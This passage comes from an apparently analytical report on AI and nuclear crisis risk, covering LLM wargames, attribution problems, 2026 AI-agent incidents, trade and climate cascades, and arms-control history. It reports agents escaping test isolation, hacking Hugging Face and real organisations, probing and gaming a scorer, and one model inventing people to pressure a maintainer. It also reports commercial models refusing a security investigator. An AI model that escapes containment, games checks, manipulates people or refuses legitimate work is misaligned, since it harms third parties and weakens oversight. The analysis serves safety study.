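Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with such accidents, both of which escalated choices by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the accident turned them into a full exchange. These are only two cases, but they fit the earlier calculation in which most of the danger comes from incidents during a crisis.

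After nuclear threats or strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In the games with a deadline, the model knew when the contest would end but did not have less time to think, so the result is better evidence about the effect of desperation than of speed. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the deadline.

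#### What the simulations can show about governments

These numbers are not reliable estimates of what governments would do. The models had nothing to lose in an imaginary war, and the game rewarded them for winning territory. Payne's tournament also had no human players for comparison. He reports that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

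The instructions also shaped the results. In Payne's games about a shift in power, the models always argued for acting before the balance changed. This is weak evidence for the theory of preventive war, because the argument came partly from the briefing. As one model noted, its scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, whereas real governments have to work out for themselves whether waiting will weaken their position.

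The simulations are more useful for judging AI as an adviser. When an official asks a language model for options in a crisis, its advice may change sharply with the wording of the question, and it may never suggest a concession. Armed forces could test a model for both problems before using it. They would need to repeat the tests for each new version, since the three models in Payne's study behaved quite differently from each other.

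### When a government blames the wrong attacker

An AI agent could also start a crisis without controlling any weapons. Suppose an American company's agent, while trying to complete a difficult task, breaks into a Chinese power company's network without being told to. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to an American data centre and find tools that a professional hacker might use. The American government truthfully denies knowing about it, but guilty governments also deny knowledge, and "our AI did it by itself" would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack.

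A defender who saw only the network traffic from two attacks in July 2026 might have struggled to tell which one had a government behind it. In one, suspected Chinese operatives used freely available AI agents for a "near-autonomous" attack on Taiwanese government systems that also affected a nuclear safety agency, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI & Quantum Computing*. In the other, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. The security researcher Joshua Saxe recalls in an interview in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that people worked out only eventually what had happened.

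American agencies have started to distinguish actions that an AI agent takes on its own from those that someone directs. Guidance they published on 16 October 2026 defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task without direction from its operator or an enemy. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries also need a common way to report such incidents, but a foreign government would still have to believe the report.

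A country is likely to be most suspicious of its rival during a crisis, when mistaking an accident for an attack would do the most harm. Suppose that in a normal year a country suffers ten serious intrusions by a rival government and ten by stray AI agents. In a crisis, the rival's intrusions rise to 40 while the stray ones stay at ten. The country would be right to become more suspicious, since its rival's share of the intrusions has risen from half to four in five. But if it retaliated for every intrusion, it would wrongly blame its rival for ten of the 50.

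In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately starts or worsens a conflict between two nuclear powers because it has something to gain. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) asks whether an AI system acting for itself could play the same part. Unlike a stray agent, such a system would need a goal that a crisis would serve and the ability to deceive two intelligence services that both have good reason to check.

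Governments have hacked each other for decades and have very rarely responded with military force. They usually investigate for weeks and then impose sanctions, issue indictments or hack back. An intrusion by a stray agent is most likely to be dangerous if it reaches a system where a government can't wait for an investigation before responding, such as the computers that warn of a missile attack.

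### Why machines might calm a crisis

Machines can also make it easier for a government to let an incident pass. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

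The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this reaction with wargames in which national security professionals faced the same crisis, but their country lost a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Those who lost a drone retaliated less. They had no dead pilots to avenge, and they would presumably have faced less public pressure.

Governments may also take more risks with drones because they have less to lose. Infobae warns that politicians who expect only robots to die will find it easier to start a war. The total risk depends on how often incidents happen and how likely each one is to spread. In the earlier calculation, two incidents a year with a 1 percent chance of spreading gave a 33 percent chance of a wider war within 20 years. If drones tripled the number of incidents but cut the chance that each would spread to 0.2 percent, the risk would fall to 21 percent.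 At 0.2 percent, drones would increase the risk only if they made incidents more than five times as common.

This evidence concerns drones that people fly remotely, and the players knew what they had lost. It doesn't cover an autonomous drone that shoots first or a clash that continues while officials are still learning about it. The restraint Lin-Greenberg found came from people, so it helps only if people decide how to respond.

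AI might give leaders more time to decide what to do in a crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba before most of them were ready, which allowed President Kennedy to discuss his options in secret for six days. He later said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first day. An AI could have a similar benefit if it noticed a rival's preparations a week before human analysts did. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing about conflict in space, think AI could strengthen deterrence by assessing threats faster and informing leaders better in a crisis. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

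But more information doesn't always help leaders. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm them with information, reinforce their blind spots and speed up escalation. The benefit probably depends on when the information arrives. A warning that comes days earlier gives leaders time to talk. An analysis that takes one minute instead of five helps only if they spend the four minutes saved checking it, and they may instead use that time to act before their rival does, especially if the rival also has a fast system.

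### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Presidents Trump and Xi had gone further, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is Bessent's own account of the meeting. A written declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin from the same summit promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It set no date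 and contained no arms control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Even if everybody keeps these promises, they leave a lot out. A rule about "major" operations doesn't cover the small automatic exchanges that would start a flash war, and a rule about the decision to launch may not cover the software that alerts a president to an attack. A president who has five minutes to approve a response and sees only what an AI has selected is involved in the decision, but may have little real chance to disagree.

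Governments have been reluctant to accept more precise rules. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, and that they objected to vague language that could restrict military development. Checking whether states obeyed such a rule would also be difficult, since satellites can count missile silos but can't inspect software. Some experts therefore favour physical safeguards, such as mechanical locks that take two people to open and cables that carry data in only one direction. Inspectors could examine a lock more easily than a program, but few governments would give foreigners access to either.

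Some governments may also see an advantage in automation. Payne describes experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because leaders are less able to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz return to the subject in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). A state that feared its rivals no longer believed its threats could find automation attractive, even though the loss of control would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

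The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. If the system's sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch. Leaders who trusted Perimeter had less need to fire on an uncertain warning. A blanket ban on automation could remove that reassurance along with the dangers, while a rule that left the launch decision to a human crew would preserve most of it.

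## How an accident can cross borders without a war

A clash between two fleets becomes a wider war only if a person or a program keeps shooting, but other accidents can do distant harm without any retaliation. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. More than 400 ships had to wait, which delayed goods bound for companies in Europe.

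Software, AI agents, trade and the climate can carry damage across borders in this way. A simple number helps explain why some failures stay small and others grow.

### How far a failure spreads

Let R be the average number of further systems that each failed system brings down. One failure then causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

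1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 systems if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failure can spread until it meets a barrier, such as a disconnected cable, or has reached every system it can.

Defenders can therefore contain a failure without blocking every path. Suppose engineers cut half of the connections along which a failure spreads, and R falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A failure that could have spread through the whole network now brings down five systems on average.

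Even when R is above 1, many failures stay small. If R is 1.5 and the number of other systems that each failed system brings down varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution), about 42 percent of failures die out by themselves, so a few harmless incidents are weak evidence that R is safely below 1.

The formula treats every system as equally exposed. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) examines how the structure of a network changes the result. In the model, each member fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours has failed. If that fraction is 18 percent, one failed neighbour is enough to make a member with five neighbours fail, but not a member with six.

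Watts found that a small failure can become huge only if the members that one failed neighbour can topple form a connected cluster stretching across the network. A failure cannot spread far in a network with very few connections, and in one with very many, most members have enough healthy neighbours to withstand the loss of one. Between these extremes, a failure can spread through the whole cluster, and then even sturdy members fall because several of their neighbours have failed. The average cluster size is given by a formula of the same form as 1/(1 − R), and it grows without limit as the network approaches the point where huge failures become possible.

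The danger of a large cascade is hardest to see in densely connected networks close to the upper limit. In one simulation of 1,000 shocks to a network whose members averaged about six neighbours, one shock brought down nearly the whole network and the other 999 died out. Nothing about that shock would have set it apart beforehand. Watts had no good data on real cascades to compare with the model, and he acknowledged that random networks are not very realistic, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

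Extra connections protect a network only if its members can usually keep working after one neighbour fails. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that more connections make a large outbreak of disease easier. Malicious software behaves like a disease, since one infected computer can infect another. Shortages are closer to Watts's model, because a factory with ten interchangeable suppliers can usually manage with nine.

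### Software: NotPetya and CrowdStrike

On 27 June 2017 a program now called NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses used for Ukrainian taxes, and had hidden NotPetya in its updates. NotPetya spread from each infected computer to others on the same network, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows for which many companies had not installed Microsoft's fixes. NotPetya brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

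NotPetya left Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk had the accounting software M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odesa office, and within hours its port terminals on several continents could not process cargo. NotPetya wiped every copy of the directory that Maersk needed to restart its network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

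NotPetya spread very quickly inside a network but did not search the whole internet for new victims. R was therefore far above 1 within many companies and probably below 1 between them, and the outbreak slowed once it had run through the networks it could reach. Staff also saved some computers by unplugging them. A month earlier, another malicious program, WannaCry, had searched the internet for victims. It largely stopped spreading when a researcher registered a web address that its code checked before running.

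NotPetya was an attack, so only its spread abroad could count as an accident. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that the attackers either could not control where it went or did not care. Western governments publicly blamed Russia and imposed sanctions, and in 2020 the United States criminally charged six Russian officers. The attack did not lead to fighting outside Ukraine.

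On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and kept many of them from restarting. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

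The update did not pass from one customer's computer to another, so R was close to zero. The damage was large because so many computers failed at the start. If N systems fail together, the expected total is N/(1 − R), and lowering R does little when N is already 8.5 million. Sending the update to a small group of customers first would have helped more, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards.

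The number of CrowdStrike customers limited how far the failure spread. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers failed, and China escaped most of the disruption because few Chinese companies use CrowdStrike. Rival countries that refuse to buy each other's software may therefore be less exposed to the same mistake, though they also have less reason to help each other repair it.

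After the update was withdrawn, technicians still had to restart many of the computers by hand and delete the faulty file, which took some companies days. The disruption ended fairly soon because the failure destroyed little data, whereas NotPetya could permanently destroy the files of companies without good backups.

### AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using AI agents that it meant to keep apart from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how one of the tens of thousands of agents in the test set up an unauthorised message board on 8 July. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it.

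About 1,200 agents eventually took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had been working on tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain, so the attack did not improve their scores.

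Cooperation spread among the agents much as a failure spreads between computers. Each message could draw in several readers, so R was well above 1 in the first hours. But only agents that OpenAI was running at the time could join, and each run eventually ended. Many stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day, before anyone at OpenAI had connected the agents with the attack.

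Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible, reports that it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran a freely available model on its own computers. It then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials.

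OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was.

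The damage could have spread much further through Hugging Face's customers, because a tampered model on its platform could have reached the systems of everyone who downloaded it. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. In Watts's model, highly connected members of a sparse network are especially likely to set off a cascade, and a company that supplies thousands of others could well be such a member.

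#### Breaches that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic dated the earliest intrusion to April. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

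One of these incidents shows how an agent can harm people it has no information about. A model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour before the registry's security system removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic describes further access from only that system, so the spread was already dying out. A package that thousands of companies installed automatically could have spread much more widely.

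Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the search missed and the company found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The list of companies later grew to include Google and Meta, whose models' break-ins appear in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The contractor Irregular had run the tests in both cases, as well as those behind the incidents at Anthropic. As with CrowdStrike, several organisations shared a weakness because they shared a supplier, although the contractor was not the only party responsible for checking the tests.

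The Associated Press reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June, and that Australia's prime minister disclosed this on 24 September. The government said that no personal information had been accessed. Researchers also found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but could not confidently trace them to OpenAI. A delay of three months, as in the Australian case, gives a government plenty of time to blame the wrong attacker.

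#### Whether faster detection is enough

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but an incident that engineers have studied for weeks is an easier test than a new one. In September, the system caught another escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

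An alert helps only if somebody can stop the agent, and warning the agent is a poor substitute for being able to switch it off. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, but Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even after the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

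A stronger barrier is to train and test models without internet access. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* says that OpenAI now prefers this for its most advanced models and has built a large store of saved web pages for them to use. Anthropic objects that complicated web research is hard to imitate offline and that isolating training systems is difficult and expensive.

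In all these cases the agents depended on computers that their developers or testers controlled, so someone could end an incident by stopping the runs. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere. An agent that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power could keep running after its developers shut down their own computers. The developers of a freely available model also could not stop an agent built on it, because anyone can run the model. OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable abilities soon.

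### Trade: the Strait of Hormuz and Taiwan's chips

A shortage usually spreads more slowly than a computer failure, because goods already at sea keep arriving and companies hold stocks. But losing a route or factory that has no good substitute can affect countries that have never dealt with it directly.

Before 2026, about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of world consumption, passed through the Strait of Hormuz between Iran and Oman, along with about a fifth of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, tanker traffic through the strait almost stopped. Oil rose above $100 a barrel in March, and Qatar, which ships its gas through the strait, halted production. The cause was a war, not an accident, but the effects reached many countries that took no part in it.

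Asian countries bought most of the oil that normally passed through the strait. The United States produces more oil than it consumes, but American drivers also paid more because buyers who lost their Gulf supplies bid for oil from elsewhere. This bidding spreads the harm but also limits it, since some people use less oil when prices are high, which leaves more for others.

Governments had prepared for such a shortage. In March the members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, their largest release ever. That equals 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. Pipelines to ports outside the strait carried some of the oil, which made the stocks last longer, but Qatar's gas had no comparable route.

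The disruption can reduce the next harvest by making fertiliser more expensive. About a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade normally passes through the strait, and a farmer who cannot afford fertiliser at planting time harvests less food months later, even if the strait has reopened by then.

Taiwan's chip factories would be harder to replace than a shipping route. A 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. The report also estimated that electronics companies worldwide would lose about $490 billion in revenue if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped for a year. Replacing the factories permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion.

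Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in its first year, or 10 percent of the world's output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. These totals are so large because they include the effects on other industries, as well as sanctions, lost trade and financial panic. Using the $10 trillion figure to estimate the cost of an accident at a chip factory would therefore be a mistake.

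The chip shortage of 2021 shows why small parts can cause large losses. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers built 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lost $210 billion in revenue. Many of the missing chips were cheap, but a carmaker can't sell a car without its brake controller. In Watts's terms, losing one neighbour, here a supplier, was enough to stop sales, however many other suppliers the carmaker had.

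Taiwan has also had real accidents. In April 2024 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck the island. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, had designed its factories for earthquakes and had most of its equipment running again within a day. A blockade would last longer and could cut off the imported fuel that Taiwan's power stations depend on.

### Food after a regional nuclear war

A nuclear war between two countries could cause hunger in a hundred others. Burning cities produce soot, and if enough of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could block sunlight for years and shorten growing seasons. The accident would be whatever started the war, but its effects on food would no longer depend on anyone's decision to escalate.

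*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (Xia et al., 2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to simulate five wars between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. The table shows three of the India-Pakistan wars.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of the second year |
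|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |

In all three wars, hunger threatens many more people than the explosions kill. But the largest scenario involves more nuclear weapons than India and Pakistan are thought to have. The last column also assumes that international food trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can at a survival ration, leaving the others with nothing.

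The assumption about trade matters most in the smallest war. In Xia and colleagues' model, that war would reduce world calorie production by about 7 percent a year for five years. The world's grain stocks equal roughly 30 percent of a year's use, so they could in principle cover that loss for about four years. But a few countries hold most of those stocks, and China alone holds about half. Whether hundreds of millions of people starved would depend largely on whether governments shared their grain.

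The rice crisis of 2007–08 is a discouraging precedent. India restricted its exports, Vietnam and others followed, and importers rushed to buy. The price of rice more than doubled within a few months, even though the world harvest was good. The crisis resembles Watts's model, because each government had more reason to keep its rice at home once others had done so. The panic eased after Japan signalled it would release rice from its stocks.

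#### The dispute over soot

The famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about this. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in more detail than earlier studies had. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, and that significant global cooling was very unlikely. Alan Robock and other researchers who expect severe cooling replied that the simulated area had too little to burn and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, before the fire could develop fully.

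Evidence from other fires is mixed. In 1991 more than 600 oil wells burned in Kuwait, and some scientists feared that the smoke would disrupt harvests across Asia. It stayed mostly in the lower atmosphere and did little harm outside the region. But smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 reached the stratosphere, where it rose further as sunlight warmed it and remained for months. Smoke from a burning city might behave either way, depending on the weather and how densely the city is built.

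*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, traced the effects of nuclear explosions through fires, smoke and climate to crops and people. It found large uncertainties at every stage and called for better data and more systematic comparisons of the models. The figure of 255 million in the table therefore depends on a particular set of assumptions, and there is no agreed estimate of its probability.

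There is less doubt that a distant event can ruin harvests by cooling the climate. The Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, and in the cold summer of 1816 crops failed in western Europe and New England. The eruption put sulphur rather than soot into the stratosphere, so it doesn't show how high smoke from a burning city would rise.

### Speed, reach and recovery

The channels differ most in how much time they leave for a response and in whether a response can undo the harm.

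| Channel | Speed | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to hours | Connected networks, or all customers of one supplier | Usually days or weeks, but some data may be lost |
| AI agents | Hours to days | Systems the agents can find and break into | Days to close the access, but stolen data stays stolen |
| Trade | Days for prices, months for some shortages | Everyone who buys the product | Months for a shipping route, years for a chip factory |
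| Climate and food | Months | Possibly the whole world | Years for the climate, and never for those who starve |

The fastest failures have mostly been the easiest to repair. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update did nearly all their damage before anyone could meet to agree on a response, but most companies were working again within weeks. By contrast, a government would have months to prepare for a failed harvest, but could do nothing to remove the soot. AI agents could break this pattern by damaging equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as the large transformers in a power grid. None of the incidents in 2026 came close to causing such damage.

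Several channels had limits that did not depend on a quick response. NotPetya ran out of connected networks to infect, the CrowdStrike failure could reach only the company's customers, and high oil prices reduced demand. The soot would eventually fall, although too late to save several harvests. The limits on AI agents are less secure because they depend on how developers currently run the agents. A developer could weaken those limits by giving its agents more time, computing power and access, even if the agents' abilities stayed the same.

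All of these channels can operate without a shift in the balance of power. Rivalry matters more for containment, which often depends on one party telling another what has gone wrong. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to realise that its own agents were responsible, even though neither company had a reason to treat the other as an enemy. Two hostile governments would probably take longer to identify the source, and the government responsible might not want to investigate.

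## Whether treaties and crisis channels can keep pace

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This was quick for diplomacy, but when the two presidents met again in November, their governments still hadn't said publicly what would count as an incident.

Technology changes faster than the rules that govern it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and ratify, and the ability it limits doubles every year, that ability will have grown to 32 times its starting level when the treaty takes effect. The treaty may then restrict things that no longer matter and fail to cover more important ones.

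In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained why it is hard for governments to start earlier, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change course but doesn't know what the technology will do. By the time its effects are clear, armies and industries depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

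Treaties did not keep pace with multiple-warhead missiles. In 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could each send warheads to several separate targets. An attacker could use one such missile to destroy several of its enemy's missiles in their silos, which made striking first more attractive. Neither superpower had deployed any yet, and each could observe the other's flight tests, so a ban would have been fairly easy to check. But the agreements of 1972 limited only missile launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union tested its own version the next year. In 1993 the United States and Russia agreed to remove multiple warheads from their land-based missiles, but that agreement never took effect.

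Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the American negotiation, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. But in April 1970, while there was still time to act, the US Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to stop deploying new strategic weapons, and its supporters were particularly worried about these missiles. The government went ahead because it wanted a way past Soviet missile defences and didn't want to give up its lead. Collingridge's dilemma explains only part of the failure, because the government went ahead after being warned.

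### How long earlier limits took

The table compares the first major use or demonstration of several kinds of weapon with the first binding international limit on them. Treaty dates are dates of signature.

| Weapon | First use or demonstration | First binding limit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | German chlorine attack at Ypres, 1915 | Hague declaration against gas shells, 1899 | Limit came 16 years earlier |
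| Biological | German agents infect Allied horses and mules, 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 years |
| Nuclear | American test in New Mexico, 1945 | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 14 years |
| Weapons in space | American nuclear explosions in space, 1958 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 5 years |
| Military AI | Possible attacks by self-guided drones in Libya, 2020 | No specific treaty | 6 years so far |

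These intervals depend heavily on what one counts. The Antarctic Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions on a continent where nobody planned to fight, and the superpowers did not cap their nuclear missiles until 1972, 27 years after the first test. The Libyan case is uncertain because the UN investigators who described the drones did not establish that any had attacked without an operator's command. Automatic ship defences entered American service in 1980, so the delay could be 46 years under a broader definition of military AI.

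The earliest rule in the table failed. The 1899 declaration prohibited projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas, and Germany had accepted it. German troops nevertheless released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Both sides were soon firing gas shells.

Other early rules have lasted. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and no country is known to have put one there. But a bomb in orbit is harder to maintain than a missile in a silo and can strike only when it passes near its target, so the superpowers may have banned something they did not much want. The treaty may yet face a better test, since American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite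 to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied.

Some late rules have achieved more than early ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention was signed in 1993, 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres, yet by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. It has not stopped every violation, since Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did much worse in its early years. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Part of the difference is probably that only the chemical convention has inspectors.

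Dates can't show whether a rule worked, because that depends on what states would have done without it. They also can't show how quickly a rule becomes obsolete, which depends a good deal on its wording. The Geneva Protocol prohibited poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so it already covered nerve agents when German chemists discovered them in 1936. The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs whatever their origin, including those that scientists later learned to engineer. Numerical limits become obsolete faster, as the naval treaties' tonnage ratios did once aircraft could sink battleships. The usual proposal for AI is also a numerical limit, on the computing power used to train a model.

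Drafting is rarely the slow part of making a treaty. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in Moscow in July 1963, after almost five years of fruitless talks. They succeeded because they left out underground tests. Instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

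This suggests that the pacing problem is only partly about speed. Governments can move quickly when they want the same thing and can check that they are getting it. Fast technological change makes both conditions harder to meet, because each side may hope to be ahead next year and nobody has had time to work out how to inspect the new weapons.

### How crisis tools work

Hotlines and rules of conduct don't limit any technology, so they are less likely to become obsolete. Rules of conduct reduce the number of incidents, and hotlines reduce the share that spread. In the earlier example with two incidents a year, halving the share that spread would cut the 20-year risk of a wider war from 33 to 18 percent, and halving the number of incidents as well would cut it to about 10 percent.

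#### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, a crucial letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington. He sent his final offer over Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each side wrote in its own language so that its own words would be on record, and each had time to think before replying. Operators sent test messages around the clock to check that the line worked and that somebody was at the other end.

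The superpowers first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, when they exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship while Soviet vessels were watching the fleet. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. This is close to the ideal case for a hotline, because an innocent movement looked threatening and the Soviet navy could check the explanation by watching where the aircraft went.

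Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Leaders can use a hotline to threaten as easily as to reassure, and they can also use it to lie. When President Carter protested over the hotline about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan leader.

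#### Calls that nobody answered

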